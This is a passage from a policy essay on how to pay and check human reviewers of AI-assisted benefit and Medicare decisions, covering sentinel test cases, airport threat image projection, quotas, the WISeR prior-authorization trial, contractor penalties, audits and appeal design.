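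Yin and colleagues prove that no payment rule based on accuracy alone avoids the problem, even a more complicated one such as a large bonus for reaching 99 percent accuracy. For a risk-neutral reviewer, who values a gamble at its average payout, the expected payment must grow at least as fast as a constant times log(1/p). That is much slower than 1/p, but it still has no upper limit. Each time the error rate halves, the same effort improves her accuracy by half as much, so the rule must pay twice as much for each extra point of accuracy.

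The proof requires a single rule to work at every error rate, however low, which is more than a real agency needs. If the agency knew the error rate was 2 percent, it could pay a bonus of about 41 to a reviewer who got all 50 of 50 cases right. In the example above, she would again choose an effort of 0.5, but her expected pay would be about 0.50 per case instead of 24.75.

So the theorem doesn't show that accuracy pay must be ruinously expensive at any particular error rate. But the bonus has other drawbacks. A reviewer who made the intended effort would fail to earn it about 40 percent of the time, while one who approved everything would earn it 36 percent of the time. As errors became rarer, the agency would have to judge reviewers over longer runs of cases to keep the cost per case down. It would also need to know the right answer in every case, which a benefits agency seldom does.

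Accuracy pay also gives reviewers little reason to look for errors in decisions where the model's confidence is high. In the invented agency, 24 percent of the 5,000 least certain denials are wrong, compared with about 5 percent of the other 15,000. A reward of 3.33 per correct decision would lead a reviewer to catch 80 percent of the errors in the uncertain files but only 18 percent in the others. Dividing her effort this way would make sense if the agency had told her accurately where the errors were, but the model's confidence is badly misleading for people with irregular earnings. She would therefore put less effort into many of the files where careful review matters most.

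Many officials are motivated by concern for the people whose claims they decide, as well as by money. But this concern, like a financial reward, can motivate less effort as wrongful denials become rarer. If catching a wrongful denial is worth 5 to a reviewer in satisfaction, she will choose an effort of 0.5 when a tenth of the denials are wrong and 0.1 when only a fiftieth are. A strong sense of duty to read every file would not weaken in this way, but an agency may not have reviewers who feel it.

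### Sentinel cases

Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers for finding errors that the agency has planted. The agency mixes sentinel cases, which are test cases with a known right answer and a wrong machine recommendation, into a reviewer's ordinary work. Suppose that 5 percent of her cases are sentinels and she receives a bonus of 10 for each one she catches. Since she cannot tell which they are, effort e earns her an expected bonus of 0.05 × 10 × e on every case. She chooses e = 0.5, and the agency pays an average of 0.25 per case. This cost stays the same even if the model becomes almost perfect, because the bonus doesn't depend on the model's own error rate.

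The agency also pays the reviewer's ordinary wage and the cost of preparing the sentinels. It can use fewer sentinels if it raises the bonus. For example, a bonus of 50 per catch, with sentinels in 1 percent of cases, gives the same average incentive. But this makes her pay less predictable. If she dislikes risk, she values a rare large bonus at less than its average and works less hard.

A reviewer who could recognise every sentinel (test case) would work only on those cases. Partial recognition does less damage, because her effort on a case depends on how likely she thinks it is to be a test. If she thinks an ordinary case has a 4 percent chance of being a test instead of 5 percent, her effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

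The most convincing sentinels are real model mistakes that someone later corrected. Yin and colleagues also suggest altering correct recommendations, which is easier in large numbers but may produce mistakes unlike the model's own. A benefits agency would find most of its corrected mistakes among successful appeals. These appeals come from people who understood the notice and challenged it, so the agency should add examples of errors that claimants seldom notice, such as wages filed under the wrong person's number.

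In the invented agency, reviewing 250 sentinels would take 125 of the 2,500 review hours, leaving time for 4,750 of the 5,000 uncertain files. If the files left out had the average error rate, reviewers would have 1,140 wrongful denials to find instead of 1,200. They would correct 912 if they caught 80 percent of them, compared with 240 if they read all 5,000 files and caught only 20 percent. Reviewers would correct more wrongful denials with the sentinels than without them if the sentinels raised the catch rate from 20 percent to just over 21 percent.

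Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on survey and protein data and reported that it saved roughly 70 to 80 percent of the budget needed for equally precise estimates. But their reviewers were simulated and put in about as much effort as the theory predicted. The scheme also did better than the alternatives when the simulated reviewers cared less about the bonus than expected, but real people can respond to a bonus in ways the simulation didn't include.

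### How people responded to bonuses

In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) tested bonuses on people, though without sentinel cases. Their premise is that checking takes effort and accepting the AI's answer does not. Suppose the gap between the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one is worth 1 to a worker, and the effort of solving a case herself is as bad for her as losing 0.1. If she is right 80 percent of the time, she does best to accept the AI's answer whenever it has at least a 70 percent chance of being right. Even without any automation bias, she therefore accepts answers with a 70 to 80 percent chance of being right, although her own would be more likely to be right.

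The researchers recruited 180 people online and gave them five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, participants could accept an AI's answer or solve it themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus a fixed bonus of 3 pence for each one they had solved themselves. A third also earned 3 pence, but their bonus was 6 pence and applied only to pictures on which the AI had low confidence. The first three rows of the table are the reported averages, and the last row is accuracy multiplied by the number of completed pictures.

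| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Approximate number correct | 16.3 | 17.0 | 15.4 |

Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's answer but had little effect on overall accuracy. The targeted bonus helped most on pictures that people generally classify better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 49.9 to 57.3 percent. Holstein and colleagues report that the small overall differences were statistically significant after they gave more weight to participants with more precise results. But those differences were only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is hard to tell from chance with 60 people in each group.

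People with the targeted bonus also completed fewer pictures, partly because they found the task more demanding. They therefore gave fewer correct answers in the five minutes than either other group. An agency with a long queue would have to decide whether somewhat better decisions on difficult cases were worth the delay for everyone else.

The fixed bonus encouraged people to claim credit for the AI's work. In 45.4 percent of cases they chose to solve the picture themselves and then gave the same answer as the AI, compared with 17.3 percent in the group without a bonus. Some had presumably reached the same conclusion themselves, but others said they had copied the AI for the money. A benefits agency would encourage the same behaviour if it paid reviewers for ticking a box marked "independently checked". Sentinels are harder to exploit because copying the model's answer always loses the bonus.

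### When a small change stops people checking

Reviewers may reduce their effort abruptly, rather than gradually, as a model improves. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a worker who can do a task herself, accept the AI's output unchecked, or use the AI and check its output. Its main result is that very small differences in how well workers can check the AI may lead them to make completely different choices. This can lower the quality of some people's work even if they are rational and know exactly how reliable the AI is.

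A small difference in the effort a task takes can have the same effect. In the researchers' illustrative example, the worker is right 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. Suppose the worker is poor at spotting the AI's errors, and accepting its output is worth 3.1 to her. If doing the task herself takes 1.3 units of effort, her own work is worth 3.2 to her after subtracting that effort, so she does it. If it takes 1.5 units, her own work is worth only 3.0, so she accepts the AI's output. She gains 0.1 by doing so, but her employer loses more than 2 because it cares much more about mistakes than she does.

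Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate the quantities in their analysis from real data. In their example, one clinician matched the experts' full diagnosis in 17 of 38 chest X-ray cases working alone and in 15 with the AI's help, but took about a third less time with the AI. The AI alone matched the experts in 14 cases. The example illustrates the trade-off well, which is all the researchers claim for it, but one clinician and 38 cases cannot show that the trade-off is common.

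If benefits reviewers behave like this, an office's average catch rate could hide large differences between them. A rate of 40 percent might mean that every reviewer catches about 40 percent of the errors, or that half catch 80 percent and the other half approve everything. The two situations would need different remedies, and sentinel results for each reviewer would help to show which one an office has.

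Mistaken beliefs about the model make the problem worse. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) shows in a theoretical analysis that people who overrate an AI may cut their effort so much that a better AI produces worse joint results. In that case, correcting their beliefs helps. But telling reviewers truthfully that the model is almost always right won't give them a reason to read the next file, so an agency may need sentinels as well.

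### Threat images at airports

Airports have used planted errors for more than two decades. In 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns and other dangerous items into the X-ray images that security staff examine. Officials hoped it would make staff more diligent. An early test plan by Maguire and Dunn concerned a task even closer to reviewing a model's output, in which an automated scanner flagged checked bags that might contain explosives and staff had to decide which were harmless.

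*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) explains that the system generally adds an image of a threat to between 1 and 4 percent of bags. When a screener presses a button to report something suspicious, the system immediately tells her whether it was a planted image. If it was, she examines the bag again without it. Besides measuring performance, the planted images counter the tendency to miss rare things, because screeners see threats more often and find out how well they are doing.

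The researchers analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more planted images were also more likely to catch the real items. Earlier evidence had been mixed, with a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another. The new result is good evidence that planted images measure a real skill. It doesn't show how much seeing them improves that skill, because the study did not compare these screeners with similar ones who never saw planted images.

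Scoring one person fairly takes many tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the individual. By their formula, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 images and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) also recommends combining many results and using a large, representative collection of threats.

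An airport screener may see a hundred bags in the time a benefits reviewer takes to read a few files. If each file takes half an hour and 5 percent of files are sentinels, a reviewer would need 1,000 hours to see 100 sentinels. If benefit files needed as many tests as X-ray images, an agency could give a reviewer a moderately reliable score after about six months of full-time review, but would need more than two years to reach a reliability of 0.9. It could measure the whole office much sooner. With 250 sentinels and a catch rate of 80 percent, the margin of error would be about five percentage points.

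### Sentinels for salaried officials

Most benefits reviewers are salaried and could not expect a bonus for each error they catch. Sentinels can still help measure and train them. The European Union requires extra training for airport screeners whose detection rate falls below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise staff based on their results. An agency could start with the training and leave out the penalties.

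Suppose a reviewer approves a denial that was planted as a test and is based on another person's wages. The system could immediately show her the wage record and the number that doesn't match. She could apply what she learned to her next real file, whereas an ordinary mistake might come to light months later or never. If many reviewers missed the same kind of error, the agency should check the screen or the instructions before blaming the reviewers.

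Penalties based on a few sentinels would be unfair, because a reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors in the long run has about a one-in-eight chance of catching six or fewer out of ten. Reviewers who fear penalties might also overturn correct denials to protect themselves.

Without a bonus, the incentive depends on how much officials care about their results. Feedback, professional pride and promotion may be enough, but the calculations for paid reviewers don't show how much effort these incentives would produce. The agency can measure the effect of feedback by giving half its reviewers immediate feedback on sentinels and comparing the two groups' catch rates after a few months.

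### Gaming, over-rejection and trust

The simplest way for a benefits reviewer to exploit sentinels is to reverse every denial. In the earlier example, this would catch every planted error and earn 0.50 per case with no effort, twice what an honest reviewer earns. Yin and colleagues' analysis doesn't cover this strategy because it assumes that reviewers change an answer only after finding an error. A benefit claim usually has only two outcomes, so rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one, which isn't true in work with many possible answers.

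The agency therefore also needs control cases, in which the model's denial is known to be right. If it mixed in as many controls as sentinels and subtracted 10 from a reviewer's bonus for each control she wrongly overturned, a reviewer who reversed every denial would end the year with no bonus, as would one who upheld every denial. A careful reviewer would keep hers. The agency could calculate bonuses at the end of the year so that nobody had to pay money back.

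Airport security has faced the same measurement problem. When a system adds a fictional threat to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, it records whether the screener found the threat but not how often she raises false alarms. Systems that show pre-recorded images of whole bags can include some without threats and measure both. Monichetti and Snyder (2000), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation of X-ray Threat Image Projection*, planned to compare misses and false alarms for real and fictional threats.

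Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. In earlier research that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of the planted images unrealistic. The airport in their study had around 1,000 threat images for each type of machine and replaced at least a tenth of them every year. A benefits agency with a smaller collection should replace its test cases more often, because reviewers talk to each other and are likely to remember an unusual file.

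A more serious problem is that if the sentinels' errors are always visible in the file, reviewers will learn to read files closely but have no extra reason to ring an employer or ask for a payslip. The agency could leave key information out of some sentinel files and supply a recorded answer when a reviewer asks for it, without contacting the real employer or claimant.

Planted errors must never affect a real claim. The agency should plant them in copies of closed files, remove or change identifying details, and keep the copies out of the payment system. If it put a false recommendation on a live claim, someone could be denied her benefit because the reviewer missed the error or the software failed. The test would also rarely work, because the agency doesn't yet know the right answer to a live claim.

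Some reviewers will see secret tests as a sign that their employer doesn't trust them. The agency can keep secret which cases are sentinels but tell reviewers how many there are, who sees the results and what happens after a miss. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew the system was monitoring them, and it still produced useful scores. Holstein and colleagues argue that workers should have a say in how much extra mental effort an incentive may demand. In a benefits office, reviewers could also help choose the sentinels, as long as nobody received a test she had written.

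### Quotas and rewards for agreement

A good sentinel programme will achieve little if managers reward closing files more strongly than finding errors. Suppose a reviewer earns 1 unit of credit, in money or her manager's approval, for each file she closes. Spending half an hour on a careful review would earn her 1.25 units, including an expected sentinel bonus of 0.25. She could skim three files in the same time and earn 3 units, even if she caught nothing.

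A strict quota, such as the 40 files a day in the earlier example, removes the choice, however large the bonus. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, time limits can similarly push workers to rely on the AI or check it less.

There is little direct evidence about quotas for officials who review a model's decisions, and the closest comes from airports. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more planted threats after ten minutes. Their detection rate fell by 2 percent at first, then faster as the shift went on. Because the study concerned tiredness in a visual task, a benefits agency can't use it to work out how many files a day are too many. The agency could find out by varying the number of files and measuring how many sentinels reviewers catch at each level.

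Rewarding reviewers for agreeing with the model is worse than paying them nothing extra. Reviewers who correct an error then lose the reward after spending effort to find the error, so they do best by approving everything. An agency can create this incentive unintentionally, for example by treating a high override rate as a sign of poor work.

Rewarding reviewers for agreeing with each other has a similar flaw. Two reviewers who approve every decision always agree. If the model is wrong in 2 percent of cases, two reviewers who each independently catch half the errors agree in 99 percent of cases. A manager who scored reviewers on consistency would therefore rate the first pair higher, even if they had read none of the cases.

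## Giving agencies and contractors a reason to want errors found

Managers often set quotas because the agency is short of money, and an agency can save money when its reviewers miss errors. Suppose the benefit in the invented agency is worth $2,000 and 18 percent of wrongly denied claimants appeal and win. The agency keeps the $2,000 in the other 82 percent of cases. Each appeal takes two hours of staff time at $50 an hour, for a total of $100. Ignoring the cost of appeals that fail, a wrongful denial saves the agency $1,622 on average (0.82 × $2,000 − 0.18 × $100).

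If the agency reviewed all 20,000 denials and caught 80 percent of the errors, it would spend $500,000 on staff time and about $2.6 million more on benefits. Claimants would gain from those payments, but the agency's accounts don't include that gain. Officials don't keep the savings from denials, and many want to pay people what they are owed. In some programmes the benefits come from a separate fund, so a denial saves nothing in the agency's own budget. Even then, the agency pays to look for errors and gets no financial return.

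A private contractor that receives a share of the savings has a stronger reason to deny claims, because its owners keep that money. Medicare is now testing this kind of contract.

### The WISeR trial

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Private Medicare plans often require doctors to get approval before treating a patient, a process called prior authorization. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely required it. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge of Medicare, extended prior authorization in traditional Medicare through a trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model.

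The trial runs until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. The services include steroid injections for back pain, fusion of the neck vertebrae, electrical nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. In each state, one private company reviews the requests with the help of AI.

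Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor can ask for approval before treating a patient and should normally get an answer within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient. A doctor can also treat the patient without asking, but the company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it. Before the company refuses a request, one of its clinicians must review it and confirm that it doesn't meet Medicare's rules. The guide doesn't require the same check before an approval, so the trial resembles the design in which a model may grant claims but a person decides every denial.

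After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise. No one can formally appeal until the doctor has provided the treatment, billed Medicare and had the bill refused, so a patient who goes without the treatment cannot appeal.

### How a denial earns money

CMS pays the company a share of what Medicare would typically have spent on the refused treatment:

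payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

The regional benchmark is what Medicare spends on average when a patient receives the treatment in that area. The discount is the share of claims for the treatment that Medicare's existing contractors refused as medically unnecessary in 2025, since the company shouldn't earn money for savings that others were already making. If the benchmark is $750 and the discount is 20 percent, the company earns $150 for the denial, before any adjustment for quality.

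The quality multiplier depends on the company's score on measures that include accuracy and timeliness. The company receives full payment for a score of at least 85 percent, 5 percent less for a score from 60 to 84 percent, and 10 percent less for anything lower. The worst possible score would reduce the $150 to $135.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that other safeguards discourage wrongful denials. A company loses its fee if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds. It can earn only one fee per patient for a given treatment and bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission, so a hasty refusal can create unpaid work. CMS also audits the companies' decisions and can demand a corrective plan, withhold payment or remove a company from the trial.

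These safeguards matter, but they depend heavily on the doctor persisting. If she gives up after the first refusal, the company keeps its fee and has no resubmission to review. If she does resubmit, the same company decides whether to approve the request and lose the $150. The clinician who must confirm each denial also works for that company. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that critics worry clinicians with heavy workloads will defer to the AI.

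The quality adjustment is also small compared with the money at stake. For example, a company that earns $150,000 from 1,000 correct denials would earn slightly more, even with the lowest quality score, if it added 136 wrongful denials and 18 percent of them were later reversed. This calculation leaves out the cost of resubmissions and the risk that CMS withholds payment or expels the company, which may be the more effective threats.

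Another safeguard reduces the number of requests the companies review. Doctors and suppliers can become exempt if they submit at least ten requests and have 90 percent approved. A company may lower that threshold but not raise it, and it earns nothing from denials while the exemption lasts.

### Why CMS pays this way

Doctors in traditional Medicare have the opposite incentive, because Medicare pays them for each service they provide. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with little or no benefit. Some of these services can also harm patients. Patients are unlikely to report that they received too much treatment, but a contractor paid for finding unnecessary treatment has a reason to look for it.

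Total improper payments are much larger. KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* puts them at $34.0 billion in traditional Medicare in 2026, or 7.3 percent of its payments. But a payment can be improper just because a document is missing, so the figure isn't an estimate of fraud or of useless care.

CMS also has some evidence that prior authorization can save money safely. An evaluation found no increase in emergency care, hospital stays or deaths after CMS began requiring it for regular, non-emergency ambulance trips. But Medicare didn't pay the reviewers in that programme a share of the savings. Private Medicare plans, which do gain financially from refusing care, are a less reassuring precedent. According to Kiowa County Press' *Medicare’s new AI experiment sparks alarm among doctors, lawmakers*, federal investigators found in 2022 that 13 percent of the plans' prior authorization denials were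 for requests they should have granted.

Prior authorization may also be poorly suited to controlling the largest cost, skin substitutes, because refusing some requests doesn't lower the price of the rest. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* found that skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on the services in the trial, and that their rising cost comes largely from higher prices.

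### The first results

Use of the selected treatments has fallen. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the six states with the rest of the country before and during the trial's first six months. Steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent and the other selected services by 19.5 percent, relative to the change elsewhere. TechTarget reports that the researchers saw no significant change in services that didn't need approval, which makes it more likely that the new requirement caused the fall.

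Neprash said they couldn't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The payment formula also fails to distinguish the two, because it counts every denial that stands as a saving, even if the patient needed the treatment.

Some companies have refused a large share of requests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records about the trial. The records show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. In Texas, officials estimated that companies approved 62 percent of requests at the first attempt, according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, in which the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered relays reporting by the Washington Post. The Texas contractor says its technology only automates approvals.

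A high refusal rate doesn't prove that the refusals were wrong, since doctors unfamiliar with the process may have sent incomplete requests. Not every company followed the incentive in the payment formula, either. Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. It would have earned nothing from those approvals, and any wasteful treatment requested would have gone ahead.

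The delays are better documented than the wrongful denials. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that CMS sent warnings to four of the six companies between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for up to 23 days. The state's contractor took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. CMS also questioned Virtix's pattern of denials. The letters show that CMS was willing to confront its contractors, at least about delays and paperwork, though as Hanson points out, they don't establish that any patient lost necessary care.

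In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a proposal to repeal the trial. A temporary funding law that expires on 11 December 2026 left the trial running.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose the invented agency pays a contractor $150 for each denial but takes the fee back if the claimant wins on appeal. If a denial that the contractor knows is wrong has an 18% chance of being reversed, the contractor still expects to keep $123 (150 × 0.82). Taking back the fee removes the profit only from denials that are overturned.

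To remove the rest, the agency has to charge a penalty, F, on top of the returned fee. The contractor gains nothing from the wrongful denial when

150 × (1 − r) − r × F ≤ 0,

which means that F must be at least 150 × (1 − r) ÷ r, or about $683. If only one wrongly denied person in fourteen got a reversal, the penalty would have to be $1,950.

Even a penalty of $683 is enough to deter a denial only when the contractor is certain that the denial is wrong. If it is 90 percent sure, it still expects to earn $15 by denying the claim. The agency would need a penalty of about $1,517 to stop the contractor from denying claims that are more likely than not valid.

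Smaller penalties can be enough when there are audits, because audits find errors that nobody appeals. The table is based on the assumptions that auditors pick denials at random, catch every error in the files they check, and can impose the penalty, as an appeal officer can. The last column is for claimants who are unlikely to appeal and have only a 5 percent chance of a reversal without an audit.

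| Share of denials audited | Chance of reversal for an average claimant | Penalty needed | Penalty needed for a claimant unlikely to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | $683 | $2,850 |
| 10% | 26% | $423 | $884 |
| 25% | 39% | $240 | $372 |
| 50% | 59% | $104 | $136 |

The last column matters because a contractor may learn who tends to appeal. With no audits and a penalty of $683, the contractor would expect to gain about $108 by wrongly denying someone who has a 5 percent chance of getting the denial reversed. Random audits protect that person much more than a penalty that depends on her appeal. Checking a quarter of the agency's 20,000 denials, at half an hour each, would cost $125,000 in staff time.

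A penalty can also be so large that the contractor grants claims it knows it should deny. Suppose appeal officers mistakenly overturn 2 percent of correct denials. With a penalty above $7,350, the contractor would expect to lose money even on a denial it knew was right, so it would grant every claim. It would start granting doubtful claims at much lower penalties.

Penalties also discourage a contractor from admitting mistakes. If it has to pay the full penalty when it corrects its own error, it loses $833, including the fee. Keeping quiet costs it only $150 on average, because the claimant will probably never get a reversal. The agency should therefore take back only the fee when a contractor reports an error before an appeal or audit finds it. A penalty slightly above $683 for errors it doesn't report then makes reporting cheaper than keeping quiet.

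### Changing how the contractor earns money

The agency could avoid most of this by paying the contractor the same amount whether it grants or denies a claim. The Contrarian objects that a system like WISeR "profits by saying no", and equal payment would remove that profit. Traditional Medicare already has an alternative for the regional contractors that normally process its claims. Hanson reports that it pays them the cost of their reviews instead of a share of the savings.

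Paying a contractor the same amount for approvals and denials can still favour one decision if it is cheaper to make. Suppose the contractor earns $30 per claim, software can approve a claim for almost nothing, and a denial requires a $25 review by a person. The contractor keeps about $30 from an approval and $5 from a denial, so it will approve too many claims. Reimbursing the contractor for each review removes that incentive but gives it little reason to work efficiently.

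Auditing grants as well as denials would help. If auditors checked a tenth of the grants, a $625 penalty for each wrongful grant they found would make a $25 review worthwhile on any claim with at least a 40 percent chance of being invalid, provided the review was accurate. For the invented agency, paying equally for grants and denials and auditing both seems better than offering a share of the savings with a penalty attached, because equal payment creates no incentive to deny that the penalties would have to overcome.

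### Paying for appeals and compensating claimants

Charging the contractor for appeals would still leave it with most of its expected gain from a wrongful denial. Suppose 30 percent of wrongly denied people appeal and 60 percent of those win, which gives the 18 percent chance of reversal used above. If the contractor paid the $100 cost of every appeal, its expected gain from a wrongful denial would fall from $123 to $93. It would also have a new reason to make appealing difficult. HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026) reports that CMS said it would penalise WISeR companies for high appeal rates, which could also give those companies a reason to discourage appeals.

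The agency would do more for claimants by paying for help with their appeals, such as an adviser or a doctor's statement. If twice as many wrongly denied people appealed and the same share of them won, r would rise to 0.36 and the necessary penalty would fall to $267. More people with weak cases would appeal too, and the longer queue would delay people with strong cases.

Compensation goes to the person who bore the loss and gives her another reason to appeal. But with an 18 percent chance of reversal, the hypothetical agency would have to pay about $9,000 on top of the $2,000 benefit to cancel its saving. If half of all wrongly denied people got a reversal, $1,900 would be enough. Smaller payments can still be worth making, because back pay alone doesn't cover the interest on a loan or the cost of an eviction. However, officials who expect to owe compensation may fight harder against a reversal,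 and taxpayers eventually pay for it.

### Publishing error rates

Publishing error figures can put pressure on an agency whose budget gives it no reason to change. This works only if voters, legislators or whoever renews the contract can act on the figures, and the figures measure actual errors. Dividing reversals by all denials, as in *Mathews*, would give the invented agency an error rate of 1.8 percent instead of the true 10 percent. The agency could lower that figure further by discouraging appeals or resisting reversals.

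An error rate from randomly chosen cases is harder to manipulate, particularly if the agency publishes the rates for both grants and denials. If it published only the rate for denials, it could lower that rate by approving every doubtful claim. The public learned much about WISeR's contracts and refusals from a lawsuit. According to EFF, the records include the companies' agreements with CMS, a guide to its audits and quality measures, and weekly reports on the number of requests. Routine publication would have let doctors and Congress examine the refusals earlier, although refusal counts alone can't show how many were wrong.

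### A reviewing body outside the agency

None of these measures works well if the institution that gains from a denial also decides the appeal. Even an honest appeal officer may hesitate to order a $2,000 payment if her manager has to find the money, and a contractor that reconsiders its own refusals has a direct stake in the outcome. WISeR only partly separates these roles. The company decides resubmissions, while appeals against unpaid bills go through Medicare's ordinary process.

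A reviewing body isn't independent if the agency sets its budget, even if it has a separate name and office. After a year with many reversals, the agency could cut that budget and let the queue grow. The delays would postpone payments, and some claimants would give up. The legislature could instead fund the body directly, appoint its members for fixed terms and forbid the agency from judging their performance by how often they reverse its decisions. Their pay shouldn't depend on the outcome of a case either, since a bonus for each reversal would bias them toward reversing.

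A fixed budget can still run out if the model gets worse and appeals increase. The body could charge the agency a set fee for every appeal, whoever wins, and collect it automatically so that the agency cannot withhold the money. At $100 each, 6,000 appeals would bring in $600,000 and pay for 12,000 hours of work. The agency would then have a reason to prevent avoidable appeals. It might do so by hiding the appeal form or granting weak claims, so someone would have to check for both.

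An outside body also has drawbacks. Its members know less about how the agency keeps its records and may take longer to understand a case. They also don't pay for the benefits they award, so they could be too generous in doubtful cases. The agency should be able to challenge a decision that it thinks is legally wrong, but if it can withhold payment during the challenge, it can still profit from delay. Paying the claimant in the meantime removes that advantage, but some of the money will be hard to recover if the agency turns out to be right.

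## Designing the appeal

An independent body can correct only the denials that someone brings to it. Suppose that in the invented agency, 400 of the 2,000 wrongly denied people appeal, along with 1,600 of the 18,000 people whom the model denied correctly. If appeal officers recognise nine errors in ten, they correct 360 wrongful denials, and the other 1,640 stand. A wrongly denied person has the same 18 percent chance of a reversal as in the contractor example, though here fewer people appeal and a larger share of them win.

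The 2,000 appeals take 4,000 hours, or about 11 hours for each error corrected. Reviewers who read the 5,000 least certain denials before they took effect needed fewer than three hours per error. Appeals look inefficient by comparison, yet some scholars would rely on them for all the human review in the process.

### The case for bringing people in only on appeal

Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, argue for this arrangement. They write mainly about medicine but intend the argument to apply to lenders, schools and employers too.

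They argue this partly because expert time is scarce and most people will accept the first decision. They also argue that having a person check every case can make the decisions worse, because people are less consistent than algorithms and irrelevant information can sway them. The experiments on automation bias and risk scores give some support to that.

Their more interesting argument is that the person affected may know something the model doesn't. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's standard example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg can make a better prediction, but broken legs are too rare for a formula to include. Cohen and colleagues give a medical version, in which an algorithm ranks patients for a kidney partly by their distance from the donor. Hawaii is so far from the mainland that a reviewer might reasonably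 make an exception for a patient there.

An appeal also gives people a say in whether a human reviews their case. Cohen and colleagues imagine fertility patients whose clinic uses AI to choose embryos. A young couple may accept the AI's choice because they can try again. An older woman with few eggs left may never have a child if the AI is wrong, so she will want an embryologist to check its choice.

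For a benefits agency, the argument from information seems stronger than the argument from cost. The model was confident about 800 of its 2,000 errors, so reviewers who start with the uncertain files never see those 800. A claimant can often spot such an error at once. For example, she knows she never worked for the employer in the wage record. The argument from information is weaker for scarce goods like kidneys, because a patient who wins an appeal moves ahead of other patients, who take no part in it and may have equally unusual circumstances.

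Cohen and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that there was "little direct empirical evidence" comparing ways of involving people, though they cited one test that let users appeal to an internal review board. They therefore argue largely by analogy with the courts. Economists have a theory of why courts allow appeals.

### Shavell's model of appeals

In 1995 Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed appeals as a way of correcting errors. A legal system can spend money on making every first decision more accurate, or it can let losers appeal and review only the decisions they challenge. Appeals are cheaper if losers have some idea whether the decision was wrong and the appeal court can often confirm that it was. People with strong cases then have more reason to appeal than people with weak ones, so the court doesn't have to search for errors.

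Suppose a claim is worth $1,000, and an appeal succeeds with probability 0.9 if the denial was wrong and 0.05 if it was right. A claimant gains by appealing when

q × V > c,

where q is her chance of winning, V is the value of the claim and c is what the appeal costs her in money, time and worry. A wrongly denied person expects to win $900 and a rightly denied one $50. Any cost between $50 and $900 therefore separates the two groups, because only the wrongly denied gain by appealing. If appealing costs less than $50, the agency can add a fee, and if it costs more than $900, the agency can subsidise it. For the invented agency's $2,000 benefit, both limits double.

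If this worked perfectly, all 2,000 wrongly denied people would appeal and nobody else would. The officers would then correct 1,800 errors instead of 360 in the same 4,000 hours.

The separation depends on officers being able to tell a wrong denial from a right one. If they reversed half of the wrong denials and 30 percent of the right ones, only a cost between $300 and $500 would separate good cases from weak ones. Even perfect separation might not last, because officers who learned that almost everyone who appealed had a good case could stop reading the files and reverse every denial. People with weak cases would then win, and more of them would appeal.

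### Why the separation fails

Even with careful officers, the cost of an appeal separates wrongly denied claimants from rightly denied ones only if they judge their chances correctly. If they don't, it can separate them by confidence instead. Suppose a claim is worth $1,000 and an appeal costs $100, which is well inside the range. A wrongly denied woman who believes that officials never change their minds might put her chance of winning at 5 percent. She expects to get $50, less than the appeal costs, so she gives up. A rightly denied man who is certain that he qualifies might put his chance at 40 percent. He expects to get $400, so he appeals.

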